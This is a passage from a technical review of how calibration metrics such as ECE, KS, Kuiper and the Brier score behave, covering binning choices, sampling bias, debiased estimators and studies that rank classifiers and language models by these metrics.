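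The number of bins alone can also change which model scores best. With a single bin, ECE compares the average prediction with the overall frequency, so it equals the absolute mean bias, and C scores best with 0. With two equal-width bins, each model's two groups separate and B scores best. Adding more equal-width bins changes nothing, because each model's two predictions are at least 0.34 apart. Someone who reported ECE at 10, 15 and 20 bins would get 0.05, 0.03 and 0.08 for A, B and C each time, and would not learn that B is 30 points off on its most confident predictions or that C's predictions are right on average.

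The type of bin can also matter. With two equal-mass bins, 400 of B's accurate predictions share a bin with its 100 bad ones. The gap in that bin is only 0.06, so B's RMS error drops from 0.095 to 0.042, and B now scores better than A on that metric too.

### Errors that cancel inside a bin

In a more extreme example from Nixon and colleagues, a two-class model answers 1,000 questions. It gets 450 wrong, each with confidence 0.52, and 550 right, each with confidence 0.58. With ten equal-width bins, all the answers fall in the bin from 0.5 to 0.6. The average confidence in that bin is 0.553 and the accuracy is 0.55, so the ECE is 0.003, which looks almost perfect.

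With twenty bins there is an edge at 0.55, which separates the wrong answers from the right ones. The gaps are now 0.52 and 0.42, and the same formula gives

$$\text{ECE} = 0.45 \times 0.52 + 0.55 \times 0.42 = 0.465.$$

Adding more metrics does not necessarily expose the problem. RMS error and MCE with the same ten bins are also 0.003, but all three values come from the same bin averages, so their agreement is not independent evidence of good calibration. The KS error, which uses a running sum instead of bins, does expose the problem. The sum falls by 0.234 over the wrong answers before the right ones bring it back up, so KS is 0.234. Ten equal-mass bins would also expose it, with an ECE of about 0.42.

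Few real models go from always wrong to always right between confidences of 0.52 and 0.58. Nixon and colleagues concede that cancellation will not always bring a badly calibrated model's ECE near zero. They worry that when ECE falls, a user cannot easily tell whether calibration has improved or errors of opposite sign are cancelling within a bin.

### Why a perfectly calibrated model scores above zero

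Hallenbeck's 123 rain forecasts showed that chance alone can raise the ECE of a perfectly calibrated forecaster well above zero. A short calculation gives the size of this bias.

Take a bin of $n$ cases in which a perfectly calibrated model has predicted $p$ every time. Since the squared gap averages $p(1-p)/n$, the observed frequency $\bar{y}$ has a standard deviation of

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

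Unless $n$ is very small, the difference $\bar{y} - p$ roughly follows a bell curve centred on zero. Positive and negative differences would average out, but ECE takes absolute values first. For a bell curve centred on zero, the average absolute value is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8, times the standard deviation:

$$\text{expected gap} \approx 0.8\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A perfectly calibrated model makes 1,000 predictions near 0.8. With ten equal-mass bins of 100 cases each, the expected gap in each bin is 0.8 × 0.04, or about 0.03. With 100 bins of ten cases, it is 0.8 × 0.126, or about 0.10. ECE averages these gaps, so the model's ECE would typically be about 0.03 with ten bins and 0.10 with 100. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 10,000 cases with ten bins and 100,000 with 100 bins.

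Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, give the general version for a bin whose true gap is $\mu$:

$$\text{expected gap} \approx \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\; s\, e^{-\mu^2/2s^2} + \mu\left[1 - 2\Phi(-\mu/s)\right]$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. When $\mu = 0$, the second term vanishes and the formula reduces to the one above. The next table applies it to 1,000 cases in which the event happens 80% of the time.

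| Model's prediction | True gap | Average ECE, 10 bins of 100 | Average ECE, 100 bins of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.032 | 0.101 |
| 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.036 | 0.102 |
| 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.054 | 0.109 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.131 |

Chance inflates measured ECE most when the model is well calibrated, so good and mediocre models get similar scores. With 100 bins, a perfectly calibrated model and one that is two points off differ by only 0.001 on average. The inflation also makes recalibration look less effective than it is. Removing a true error of 0.05 lowers measured ECE by about 0.022 with ten bins and by only 0.008 with 100.

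So far the models are still ranked correctly on average. The ranking can be wrong when models differ in accuracy, because the bias shrinks with $p(1-p)$, which is small near 0 and 1. Suppose one model always states 99% and is right 97% of the time, while another always states 80% and is right 80% of the time. With ten bins of 100 cases, the first has an average ECE of about 0.021 and the second 0.032. The overconfident model would usually look better calibrated than the perfectly calibrated one.

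### Subtracting the chance part

The correction is easiest for squared gaps. In a bin with a true gap of $\mu$, the expected squared gap is $\mu^2 + s^2$, so the chance part is simply added on. An analyst can estimate $s^2$ from the outcomes in the bin and take it away:

$$\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\left[(\bar{y}_b-\bar{p}_b)^2 - \frac{\bar{y}_b(1-\bar{y}_b)}{n_b-1}\right]$$

For example, suppose 85 events occur in a bin of 100 cases with a prediction of 0.80. Subtracting the estimated chance part, 0.0013, from the squared gap of 0.0025 leaves 0.0012. Its square root is 0.035, compared with the raw gap of 0.05. Ordinary ECE has no equally simple correction, since the bias of an absolute gap depends on the true gap, which the analyst is trying to estimate. Taking the square root also brings back some bias, because averaging square roots gives a different result from taking the square root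 of an average.

*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) finds that, on CIFAR-10, the debiased estimator is much closer to the true error than the uncorrected one. The difference affects which model a developer would choose. The paper's recalibrated models output one value per bin, so using more bins keeps more of the original model's detail. According to the debiased estimate, a developer who wanted a calibration error below 1.5% could safely use 100 bins. The uncorrected estimate would allow only 15, which would make the mean squared error 13% higher.

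Debiasing corrects only for the effect of chance. In Nixon and colleagues' ten-bin example, the model is off by more than 40 points on every answer, but its debiased error is slightly negative because the squared gap of 0.000009 is smaller than the estimated chance part of 0.00025. A debiased error also can't replace a significance test. *T-Cal* (2022) calculates both for recalibrated image classifiers and finds that the debiased errors are typically tiny and have no clear relation to whether the test rejects calibration.

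### Simulations fitted to real networks

Bins of identical predictions simplify the arithmetic but don't resemble a neural network's output. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, started from the outputs of ten trained image classifiers. For each classifier, they fitted one smooth curve to the distribution of its confidences and another to its accuracy at each level of confidence. They treated these curves as the truth, calculated the true error from them, and drew 1,000 artificial datasets to measure how far the average estimate was from the true error. They squared the gaps between confidence and accuracy throughout because, they argued, very large errors do the most harm.

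With the usual 15 bins, equal-mass bins gave less bias than equal-width bins on all three image collections. The advantage was smaller for the ImageNet networks, whose confidences are less concentrated in the top bin. The least biased number of bins grew with the size of the dataset, since a larger dataset can fill more bins before sampling noise dominates.

Roelofs and colleagues therefore proposed ECE-sweep, a metric that sets its own bin count. It starts with two equal-mass bins and adds one at a time as long as the observed frequency rises from each bin to the next. When this pattern breaks, it returns to the previous count. The idea is that accuracy ought to rise with confidence, so a dip probably means that the bins have become too small. In the simulations fitted to real networks, the average bias of ECE-sweep was about 30% smaller than that of the debiased estimator with equal-mass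 bins. The debiased estimator did better for perfectly calibrated models. Both metrics did better than ordinary ECE.

The bias also affected which recalibration method looked best. Roelofs and colleagues compared three methods on each of the ten networks. Ordinary ECE and the fitted curves gave the same best method for three networks, while ECE-sweep and the fitted curves agreed for seven. Choosing at random would match the fitted curves about one time in three, so ordinary ECE did no better than chance here. But ten networks are a small sample, and the fitted curves only estimate the truth. The comparison may also favor ECE-sweep, which assumes that accuracy rises with confidence, as it does in all the fitted curves.

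Another of their simulations measured how much data is needed to detect miscalibration. At a 5% false-alarm rate, they needed more than 10,000 cases to detect a true error of 0.02 reliably. With fewer than 500 cases, the error had to exceed 0.10. These limits applied to both ECE-sweep and ordinary ECE. Many published differences are below these limits, including the slight rise in ECE that Guo and colleagues measured on Reuters articles.

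### Cumulative metrics and very small bins

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues used simulations to argue for dropping bins altogether. They generated calibrated and miscalibrated datasets of increasing size and calculated ECE with 16 cases per bin at every size. ECE was about the same for both kinds of data, and more data did not help. This is due to sampling bias. With 16 cases per bin and predictions spread evenly from 0 to 1, the formula for this bias gives an ECE of about 0.08 from chance alone, whether the dataset has ten thousand cases or a million.

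The KS and Kuiper statistics easily distinguished calibrated from miscalibrated data, shrinking towards zero as the calibrated datasets grew but levelling off well above zero on the miscalibrated ones. In one miscalibrated dataset of 32,768 cases, the Kuiper statistic was only 0.023, but that was ten times the standard deviation of the total error expected from chance alone, which is practically impossible for a calibrated model.

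Keeping 16 cases in each bin is unusual, though. Most people fix the number of bins, so each bin holds more cases as the data grow. With 15 bins and 32,768 evenly spread predictions, each bin holds about 2,200 cases and chance adds less than 0.01 to ECE. Lane's summary of the simulations, that ECE cannot distinguish calibrated from miscalibrated classifiers as the sample grows, therefore holds only if each bin keeps few cases. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues allow that ECE could plausibly be a decent metric on the full ImageNet training set of 1.28 million images, where it varied little with the number of bins.

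The argument for cumulative metrics is stronger for datasets of a few hundred or a few thousand cases, where any choice of bins sacrifices either detail or reliability. Cumulative metrics don't use bins, although chance raises them above zero too, even when the predictions are calibrated. For 1,000 calibrated predictions near 0.8, their large-sample theory implies an average KS of about 0.016 and an average Kuiper statistic of about 0.020, compared with 0.03 for ten-bin ECE. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) cites these results as its reason for using the Kuiper statistic instead of ECE or the curve-based ICI.

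### A steady metric can still measure the wrong thing

Gruber and Buettner simulated models with perfect, mediocre and bad calibration and calculated ECE on test sets of different sizes. As their formula predicts, ECE fell as the test set grew, and it fell most for the perfectly calibrated model.

They then turned to real networks, whose true calibration is unknown, and checked only whether each metric kept the same value on smaller test sets as on the full 10,000 images. KS and the square root of the Brier score did. All the others changed, including a debiased error with 15 equal-mass bins. If a network is overconfident nearly everywhere, its running sum moves steadily in one direction, and KS is close to the mean bias. Chance affects the mean bias much less than it affects a sum of absolute gaps, which probably explains why KS was stable.

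The Brier score is steady because it is a plain average over cases, but most of it may have nothing to do with calibration, as with Hallenbeck's forecasts. Gruber and Buettner use its square root as an upper bound on the calibration error, though this bound can be very loose. The score is much more useful for comparing one network before and after recalibration. They prove that if recalibration never maps two different outputs to the same value, as with temperature scaling, the change in the Brier score equals the change in the squared error of full calibration. In their experiments, small test sets made most other metrics understate the benefit of recalibration, sometimes so much that calibration seemed to have worsened.

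In *From Uncertainty to Precision*, Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and colleagues (2024) tested whether metrics follow the true error. They generated outcomes from known probabilities, then distorted the probabilities, for instance by cubing them or taking their cube root, and treated the results as a model's predictions. For each distortion, they drew 200 samples of 2,000 cases and compared several metrics with the true error, measured as the mean squared distance between the distorted and true probabilities. A score based on local regression, similar to ICI but with squared gaps, followed the true error closely and was near zero without distortion. The Brier score rose and fell with the true error but was above 0.23 even for the true probabilities, and ECE did poorly.

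ECE may have performed poorly partly because the paper's formula compares the average predicted probability of the event with the share of correct classifications. Suppose a calibrated model gives an event a probability of 0.30. It classifies the case as negative and is right 70% of the time, so this version of ECE gives a gap of 0.40, while the usual two-class version gives zero. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the local-regression score but weak evidence against ordinary ECE.

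Leznik reports the most extreme ranking result, a setting where ECE ordered pairs of models correctly only 40% of the time, worse than chance, while the soft-label metric SMECE did so 90% of the time. The simulation compared five models: one with the correct probabilities, one overconfident, one underconfident, one whose probabilities were 15 points too high, and one that guessed at random. Leznik repeated the ten pairwise comparisons on 1,000 artificial datasets. In the 40% setting, the true probabilities ranged from about 0.18 to 0.82, and the model with exactly those probabilities scored worse on ECE (0.33) than random guessing (0.26).

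The cause is again that the simulation rounds each probability to 0 or 1, so an event with a 51% chance always happens. A prediction of 51% is badly calibrated against such outcomes, and an overconfident prediction is closer, as ECE correctly measured. The 40% figure therefore shows the damage done by rounding probabilistic labels and does not apply to ordinary outcomes.

Leznik also argues that random outcomes would favour a prediction of 0.99 over a correct 0.51. This is true when each prediction is scored separately by absolute error, which is not a proper scoring rule. ECE compares the average prediction in a bin with the average outcome, so in a large bin of such cases it would be close to 0 for the correct prediction and about 0.48 for the overconfident one.

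### How often such cases arise

A constructed example can show that something is possible, but not that it is common. Models A, B and C each win on a different metric because their numbers were chosen to produce that result. Gruber and Buettner's theory allows even stranger models. For example, a ten-class model could give every class a probability of almost exactly 10%, in lists that differ only in distant decimal places, with each list always going with one particular class. Every class-wise and top-label metric could be zero, even though the decimals would identify the right class with certainty. Nobody would build such a model on purpose, and training is unlikely to produce one.

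The metrics may differ less on real models if each model's errors mostly have the same sign. When a network is overconfident at every level of confidence, its errors don't cancel, and with plenty of data ECE, the absolute mean bias and KS converge to the same number, whatever the bins. Those three metrics would then rank a set of such networks identically, although RMS error and MCE could still rank them differently. A simulation cannot show how many real networks are like this, because its designer chooses the errors.

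Fitting the simulation to real networks helps only partly. Roelofs and colleagues checked that their artificial data gave nearly the same ECE as the real data, but their accuracy curves always rise smoothly, which rules out sudden jumps like the one in Nixon and colleagues' example. Results can also depend heavily on the assumed distribution. One kernel-based estimator had done well on its inventors' artificial data, which had bell-shaped classes. Roelofs and colleagues tried it with six other estimators on data resembling real networks, and it had by far the largest bias. It had the smallest bias when they kept the realistic confidences but made the models perfectly calibrated.

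## Experiments that rank the same models by many metrics

To find out how often metrics disagree about real models, researchers rank a set of trained models from best to worst calibrated under many metrics and compare the rankings. The two main studies of this kind both predate 2025, and their results conflict. Nixon and colleagues found that the best recalibration method depended heavily on the metric. Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, found that most metrics ranked networks in much the same order.

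The two studies measure agreement with different rank correlations. Spearman's, for $n$ models whose places in the two rankings differ by $d_i$, is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Nixon and colleagues print this formula without the square. The missing square is presumably a misprint, because without it the result cannot fall below about 0.62 for eight models or 0.70 for ten, and all the correlations they report are lower. Tao and colleagues use Kendall's correlation. It is the share of pairs of models that two metrics put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders, so two metrics that agree on three quarters of the pairs have a correlation of 0.5. Kendall's correlation is usually smaller than Spearman's for the same rankings, so the numbers from the two studies are not directly comparable.

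### Eight recalibration methods under 32 metrics

Nixon and colleagues trained one image network on CIFAR-10, recalibrated it in eight ways, and ranked the results by each of the 32 metrics that their five switches generate. Histogram binning replaces each prediction with the frequency observed in its bin on held-out data, and the class-wise version does this separately for each class. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. Vector scaling extends temperature scaling by using one multiplier per class, and matrix scaling uses a full matrix of multipliers. The counts below come from the published rankings.

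| Recalibration method | First places | Last places | Range of places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap histogram binning | 10 | 3 | 1–8 |
| Class-wise histogram binning | 7 | 5 | 1–8 |
| Temperature scaling | 4 | 0 | 1–7 |
| Temperature scaling tuned on ECE | 4 | 0 | 1–7 |
| Neural network scaling | 4 | 0 | 1–7 |
| Isotonic regression | 3 | 7 | 1–8 |
| Matrix scaling | 0 | 4 | 2–8 |
| Vector scaling | 0 | 13 | 4–8 |

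Six of the eight methods come first under some metric, and three of those six come last under another. Someone who wanted to promote any of the six could choose a metric that ranks it first. Ordinary temperature scaling comes first only under metrics that use the top label, equal-width bins and all classes pooled, which are the settings of ECE and of its variant with squared gaps. Four metrics fit this description, but only two are distinct, because the threshold has no effect on top-label metrics when there are only ten classes. With equal-mass bins and the other settings unchanged, temperature scaling drops to fifth.

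The average Spearman correlation, computed from the published ranks, is 0.20 over all pairs of the 24 distinct metrics. Nearly all of this agreement comes from vector scaling, which ranks sixth or lower under all but one of the metrics. For the other seven methods, the average correlation is 0.02, so two metrics picked at random agree on their order about as well as two random orderings would.

Some pairs of metrics agree much better than that, and the differences between pairs are informative.

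| Metrics compared | What changes | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ECE and its equal-width variant with squared gaps | Gaps are squared | 0.81 |
| ECE and static calibration error (SCE) | All classes count, each separately | 0.38 |
| ECE and equal-mass ECE | Type of bin | 0.31 |
| SCE and adaptive calibration error (ACE) | Type of bin | 0.98 |

ECE and SCE measure different quantities, so a low correlation between them may reflect a real difference between the methods. But ECE and equal-mass ECE both estimate the true ECE, so their correlation of only 0.31 suggests that the differences between several of the methods were smaller than the error in measuring them. Readers can't confirm this directly from the published table because it gives only ranks, which treat a lead of 0.0001 the same as a lead of 0.01.

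Other results from the same paper include the scores, and some of those differences are large. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in a thousand classes, the original network had an ECE of 0.067. Ordinary histogram binning reduced it to 0.015, while class-wise histogram binning raised it to 0.083. When Nixon and colleagues instead calculated the error for each class separately, the original network scored 0.224, ordinary histogram binning 0.181 and the class-wise version 0.156. So class-wise histogram binning was the worst of the three by one metric and the best by the other. Each method did best on the metric most like itself. (Chance probably accounts for much of the class-wise error, as the standard ImageNet validation set has only 50 images per class.)

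The same happens when a developer tunes the temperature directly on a calibration metric. On ImageNet, tuning on metrics that pool the classes gave an average ECE of 0.021, while tuning on metrics that treat classes separately gave 0.059. This mainly shows that tuning on metrics similar to ECE lowers ECE.

Nixon and colleagues also compared ten networks of the same architecture on each of three image collections. They grouped the metrics by their settings and averaged the rank correlations within each group. The averages ranged from 0.43 to 0.62 on CIFAR-10, from 0.17 to 0.29 on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and from 0.11 to 0.35 on MNIST (handwritten digits). Nixon and colleagues had expected the metrics to agree on which networks were best and worst calibrated.

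They also checked whether each metric ranked recalibration methods the same way when they varied the number of bins between 10 and 50. The mean rank correlation was 0.59 for metrics with equal-mass bins and 0.37 for those with equal-width bins. Metrics that count all classes were also more stable (0.60) than those that count only the top label (0.36).

Nixon and colleagues recommend equal-mass bins, separate treatment of classes and squared gaps. The evidence for squared gaps is mixed. They raised agreement between metrics from 0.43 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.19 on MNIST, and they made rankings less stable across bin counts (0.43, down from 0.54). Equal-mass bins made rankings more stable across bin counts but lowered agreement between metrics on all three collections. Neither agreement between metrics nor stability across bin counts shows that a ranking is correct.

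These results come from few models. With eight items, two unrelated rankings have a correlation above 0.38 or below −0.38 about a third of the time. Nixon and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the scores or the correlations. This is common in the field, and Lane notes that researchers rarely test whether two models' calibration differs significantly, because it is hard to work out how large a difference chance alone would produce.

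### 117,702 networks under 102 measurements

Tao and colleagues used far more models, taken from NATS-Bench, a public collection of small convolutional networks for studying automated network design. Its 39,234 architectures comprise 6,466 distinct patterns of connections between layers and 32,768 combinations of layer widths. Each is trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced ImageNet with 120 classes and images of 16 by 16 pixels, giving 117,702 trained networks.

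For each network, Tao and colleagues calculated five binned metrics at nine bin counts from 5 to 500, before and after temperature scaling, for a total of 90 measurements. They also took twelve other measurements, including KS calibration error, two kernel-based metrics, log loss and the Brier score.

Before temperature scaling, most metrics ranked the networks much as ECE did, whether they used bins, kernels or a running sum. Equal-mass ECE, KS and one of the kernel metrics agreed closely with ECE both among the 1,000 most accurate networks on CIFAR-10 and in larger groups that included poor ones. Log loss and the Brier score also gave broadly consistent rankings. Tao and colleagues conclude that ECE is more reliable than its critics suggest, at least for ranking.

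Some of their figures show why ECE and KS agree so well. In twelve searches for accurate, well-calibrated architectures, the networks found had ECEs between 3.90% and 4.25%, and each network's KS was only 0.01 to 0.06 percentage points lower than its ECE. Almost all of these networks' errors evidently had the same sign, so they rarely cancelled in the running sum.

The main exception was class-wise calibration error with equal-mass bins, which correlated negatively with the established metrics on the reduced ImageNet. Tao and colleagues suggest that it may be unreliable because equal-mass bins divide the many tiny probabilities finely and lump together the few large ones. That is plausible for the reduced ImageNet, which has 120 classes, and the effect was weaker on CIFAR-10, which has ten. But the disagreement does not show that the metric is wrong, because most of the others measure top-label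 calibration or overall accuracy rather than how well the networks are calibrated on each class.

The choice of dataset mattered more than the choice among most metrics. A network's ECE on CIFAR-10 was a weak predictor of its ECE on CIFAR-100, which has similar images but more classes. ECE on CIFAR-10 was uncorrelated with ECE on the reduced ImageNet overall, and negatively correlated with it among the 1,000 most accurate networks. Reporting several metrics on one dataset would not have revealed this dependence on the dataset.

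The networks' ECE rankings before and after temperature scaling were almost uncorrelated. The number of bins also mattered much more after scaling. ECE roughly doubled with 100 bins and rose fivefold with 500, whereas before scaling it had risen only slightly. Rankings at 100 and 500 bins barely correlated. Tao and colleagues therefore advise anyone comparing recalibrated models to report results over a range of bin counts. They also found that bin count mattered more for networks trained for 12 passes through the data than for those trained for 200.

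They found similar patterns in smaller sets of other models, including eleven vision transformers, six well-known convolutional networks trained with three different loss functions, and seven image models pretrained on very large web collections. All were image classifiers, and temperature scaling was the only recalibration method applied after training.

### Near-ties and sampling noise

The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Tao and colleagues found that metrics agreed when ranking networks that had not been recalibrated, while Nixon and colleagues found disagreement mostly when ranking recalibrated versions of one network. If models differ widely in calibration, the differences exceed measurement error, and metrics that estimate similar quantities will rank the models alike. Recalibration removes most of the miscalibration from every model, so the remaining differences are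 small and sampling noise can change the order. This explanation is an inference from their results, and neither study was designed to test it.

A simple calculation shows the size of the noise. Suppose two networks each classify 8,000 test images, the number left in the CIFAR-10 test set after Tao and colleagues reserved a fifth for temperature scaling. Both are right 94% of the time, but one assigns 94% confidence to every image and the other assigns 98%. If the images are spread evenly over the bins, the average measured ECE is as follows.

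| Network | 15 bins | 100 bins | 500 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| States 94%, right 94% | 0.8% | 2.1% | 4.5% |
| States 98%, right 94% | 4.0% | 4.1% | 5.5% |

The calibrated network's ECE rises more than fivefold from chance alone, while the overconfident network's rises by less than half. Tao and colleagues observed the same contrast in real networks, whose ECE grew proportionally more after temperature scaling than before it. Confidence varies in real networks, so the exact values would differ, but the growth in ECE after scaling is about what noise would produce.

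Noise also explains the loss of agreement. From one test set to another, chance would move the 15-bin ECE of either network by roughly 0.2 percentage points. If two metrics estimate the same quantity with independent errors of equal size, their expected correlation is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2+\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{true}}$ is the spread of the models' true errors and $\sigma_{\text{noise}}$ the spread due to chance. With a true spread of 2 points and noise of 0.2, the correlation is 0.99. With a true spread of 0.1 points it is only 0.2. (This is an ordinary correlation, but a rank correlation would fall in a similar way. In practice, metrics calculated on the same images share part of their noise, which makes them agree somewhat more than the formula suggests.)

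The best evidence for this account is the before-and-after comparison by Tao and colleagues, because only the temperature changed while the networks, images and metrics stayed the same. For the seven web-pretrained models, they found that correlations between different metrics also weakened after scaling, so the effect is not limited to bin counts. The ten-network experiments by Nixon and colleagues are also consistent with this account. Networks with identical architectures probably differ little in calibration, especially on MNIST, where modern networks make few mistakes. Agreement between metrics was generally lowest on MNIST.

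In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) compared ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks, on CIFAR-100. They set each ensemble to its own best temperature and used the thresholded version of ACE. The ranking changed with both the threshold and the number of bins. They add that the metric's bias can differ between models, so even a metric that works well for tracking one model may be unfair for comparing several.

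Ashukha and colleagues nevertheless argue that researchers should compare models only after temperature scaling. On ImageNet, averaging predictions over altered copies of each test image made a deep ensemble's log loss worse before scaling but better after it. A developer who plans to recalibrate should care about the second result. However, ECE rankings are least stable after scaling, when the comparison matters most to such a developer. Ashukha and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing log loss at the best temperature, which needs no bins. But that score correlates above 0.95 with accuracy, so it reveals little about calibration specifically.

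If noise is the cause, recalibrated models should rank consistently when there is enough data. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) offers a partial test using image segmentation, where a model assigns a class to every pixel. It recalculated ECE with 20 to 50 bins, and average calibration error, which weights every occupied bin equally, with 15 to 40. The ranking of recalibration methods stayed stable across bin counts. One photograph can supply hundreds of thousands of pixels, so each bin holds far more cases than in ordinary image classification, although neighbouring pixels are not independent.

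Large differences also tend to persist when the bin count changes. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) studied clinical prediction models and found substantially higher calibration error for patients' positive labels than for negative ones at every bin count, even though the overall ECE changed moderately.

Repeating an experiment on fresh data can separate noise from a real difference, because two tied models should each win about half the time. Leznik reports that neither ECE nor SMECE could correctly order an underconfident model and one whose predictions were uniformly too high, and attributes this to nearly equal errors in samples of 1,000 cases. But both metrics got the order "wrong" in all 1,000 repetitions, which noise would not produce. They must have consistently given the better score to the model that Leznik expected to lose.

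For the same reason, reporting ECE at several bin counts can help show that a ranking is unreliable, but it is a poor way to choose between closely matched models. If the order changes between 10 and 50 bins, the models are probably too close to separate with that metric and test set. Using 500 bins mostly adds noise. A confidence interval for the difference in ECE would show the problem more directly, and a larger test set might solve it.

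### Disagreements that more data would not remove

Near-ties cannot explain all the disagreement between metrics. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison of recalibration methods, has plenty of data and still finds that two common metrics favour different kinds of method. It tested dozens of methods on 1,791 combinations of model and dataset, most using tabular data and the rest images. Its main measure is the improvement in the Brier score after recalibration. For each experiment, it calculates the share of rival methods that a method beats, then averages this win rate over the experiments, with 95% confidence intervals from resampling.

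The methods differed less on tabular data than on images. For older models on two-class tables, the best method had a win rate of only about 0.6, compared with about 0.5 for the unmodified models. For image classifiers with more than two classes, the best method, a regularized form of matrix scaling, had a win rate near 0.95, while the unmodified models were below 0.2. A small change in the metric could plausibly reorder most of the methods on the tables but would be unlikely to change the winner on the images.

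Methods based on bins ranked well on 15-bin ECE, but they often made the Brier score worse on the tables. The two metrics conflict because histogram binning gives the same probability to every case in a bin, so it can lose information about which of those cases are more likely to be positive. This loss worsens the Brier score but does not affect ECE. Berta and colleagues therefore report ECE only as a diagnostic, not to rank methods, and note that binned metrics favour binned methods. This is consistent with the rankings by Nixon and colleagues, in which the two forms of histogram binning took 17 of the 32 first places.

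Metrics conflict even more sharply for regression models, which predict a quantity instead of a class. Such a model might predict a house price of 300,000 with a standard deviation of 20,000. It is well calibrated if its actual errors are as large as the stated uncertainty implies. Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues trained a small ensemble on each of 16 real and 10 synthetic datasets and compared 13 metrics (*Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty*, 2026).

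On the real datasets, the metrics formed two main families: log loss and other scores for the whole predicted distribution, and metrics that compare stated uncertainty with observed errors in bins or at several confidence levels. Metrics within each family mostly agreed, but the correlations between families ranged from strongly positive to moderately negative. On one dataset, the ensemble was rated highly reliable under the first family but worst of all 16 under the second.

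These correlations come from ranking datasets, each with its own model, rather than rival models on the same data. The first family also includes the root-mean-square prediction error, which ignores stated uncertainty. Its members may therefore be correlated because they all reflect accuracy, or even because of the units of measurement, since several are expressed in the units of the target. If the targets were on different scales, a dataset of prices in euros would score worse than one of lengths in metres, however well calibrated the models were.

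The recalibration experiment is more relevant to choosing a method. Wibbeke and colleagues applied four recalibration methods to each real dataset and ignored changes of less than 3%. For nearly every combination of method and dataset, at least one metric improved while another got worse, so a researcher who reports only one metric can present the same recalibration as a success or a failure.

Wibbeke and colleagues then tried to settle which metrics to trust by simulating calibrated predictions and distorting them. The expected normalised calibration error (ENCE) and a score for prediction intervals detected the distortions most consistently. ENCE compares stated and actual errors among predictions with similar stated uncertainty, while the interval score penalises both excessive width and missed targets. The test is less decisive than it looks because one distortion may have improved the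 predictions. It multiplied every predicted value by 0.9, and several scores improved. The researchers count this as a mistake by the scores, but shrinking a noisy prediction by 10% reduces its expected squared error whenever the true value is less than about 4.4 standard deviations from zero.

Wibbeke and colleagues also found that results were unstable with fewer than about 500 to 1,000 cases, but changing from 10 bins to 7 or 15 made little difference. They recommend ENCE as the most practical choice but also advise reporting several metrics with a sound theoretical basis.

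### Language models

Many studies ask language models to state their confidence as a number, and the models tend to give round numbers, which complicates binning. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2's ECE on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, differed by up to about 13% in relative terms between 10 and 20 bins. Most answers came with a confidence of 90, 95 or 100. Ten equal-width bins normally put all three values together, while twenty bins have an edge at 95. Because the difference comes largely from where the edges fall, a larger test set would not remove it, but giving each stated value its own bin would.

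Comparisons with large gaps are again more stable. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) tested two language models, LLaMA-3 and Aya, on exam questions in several languages and computed ECE with 5 to 25 bins. Both models were much better calibrated in English than in other languages at every bin count. With ten bins or more, LLaMA-3's ECE outside English stayed between 22.8% and 23.3%, and Aya's between 26.8% and 28.3%. The Brier score showed the same overall pattern.

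The two metrics disagreed sharply in one case. LLaMA-3 had its worst ECE in Chinese, 41.9%, but nearly its best Brier score outside English. This happened because the model failed at answering the questions. For a model that gives every answer the same confidence, the Brier score is the squared calibration gap plus $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is its accuracy. The second term is zero if the model is always right or always wrong, so a model whose accuracy has collapsed can have a fairly good Brier score despite poor calibration. The paper advises against interpreting calibration metrics where accuracy is at or below chance.

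Accuracy can also make metrics agree. In experiments averaged over six model sizes, *Clustered Calibration* (2025) found a rank correlation of 0.94 between ECE and the Brier score, and −0.83 between ECE and accuracy. A metric of local miscalibration had a correlation of only 0.21 with the Brier score. When more accurate models also have lower ECE, two metrics can rank models the same way without providing independent evidence about calibration.

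Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* that this problem undermines many comparisons of language models. They compared small models with large ones, and models with and without step-by-step reasoning, on five question sets and with three ways of obtaining a confidence. The larger the gap in accuracy between two models, the larger the gap in ECE tended to be (correlation −0.67). They then compared the models at equal accuracy, for instance by using only questions that both got right or both got wrong, or by giving more weight to the stronger model's mistakes. Depending on the setting, the model with the better original score lost its lead in up to 53% of the comparisons by size and up to 65% of those by reasoning mode. This happened with both ECE and the Brier score, so choosing between them would not have avoided it.

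Whether these reversals correct an error depends on what the metric is meant to measure. Suppose a strong model states 90% on every answer and is right 90% of the time, while a weak one states 85% and is right 60% of the time. The strong model is perfectly calibrated, and the weak one has an ECE of 0.25. Reweighting the strong model's answers to an accuracy of 60% gives it an ECE of 0.30, so it now looks worse than the weak one. Yet a user could rely on the strong model's stated 90% but not on the weak model's 85%. The reweighted score is more informative about how confident a model is in its wrong answers. Yang and colleagues propose reporting it alongside the ordinary metrics.

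## What theorems say about a best metric

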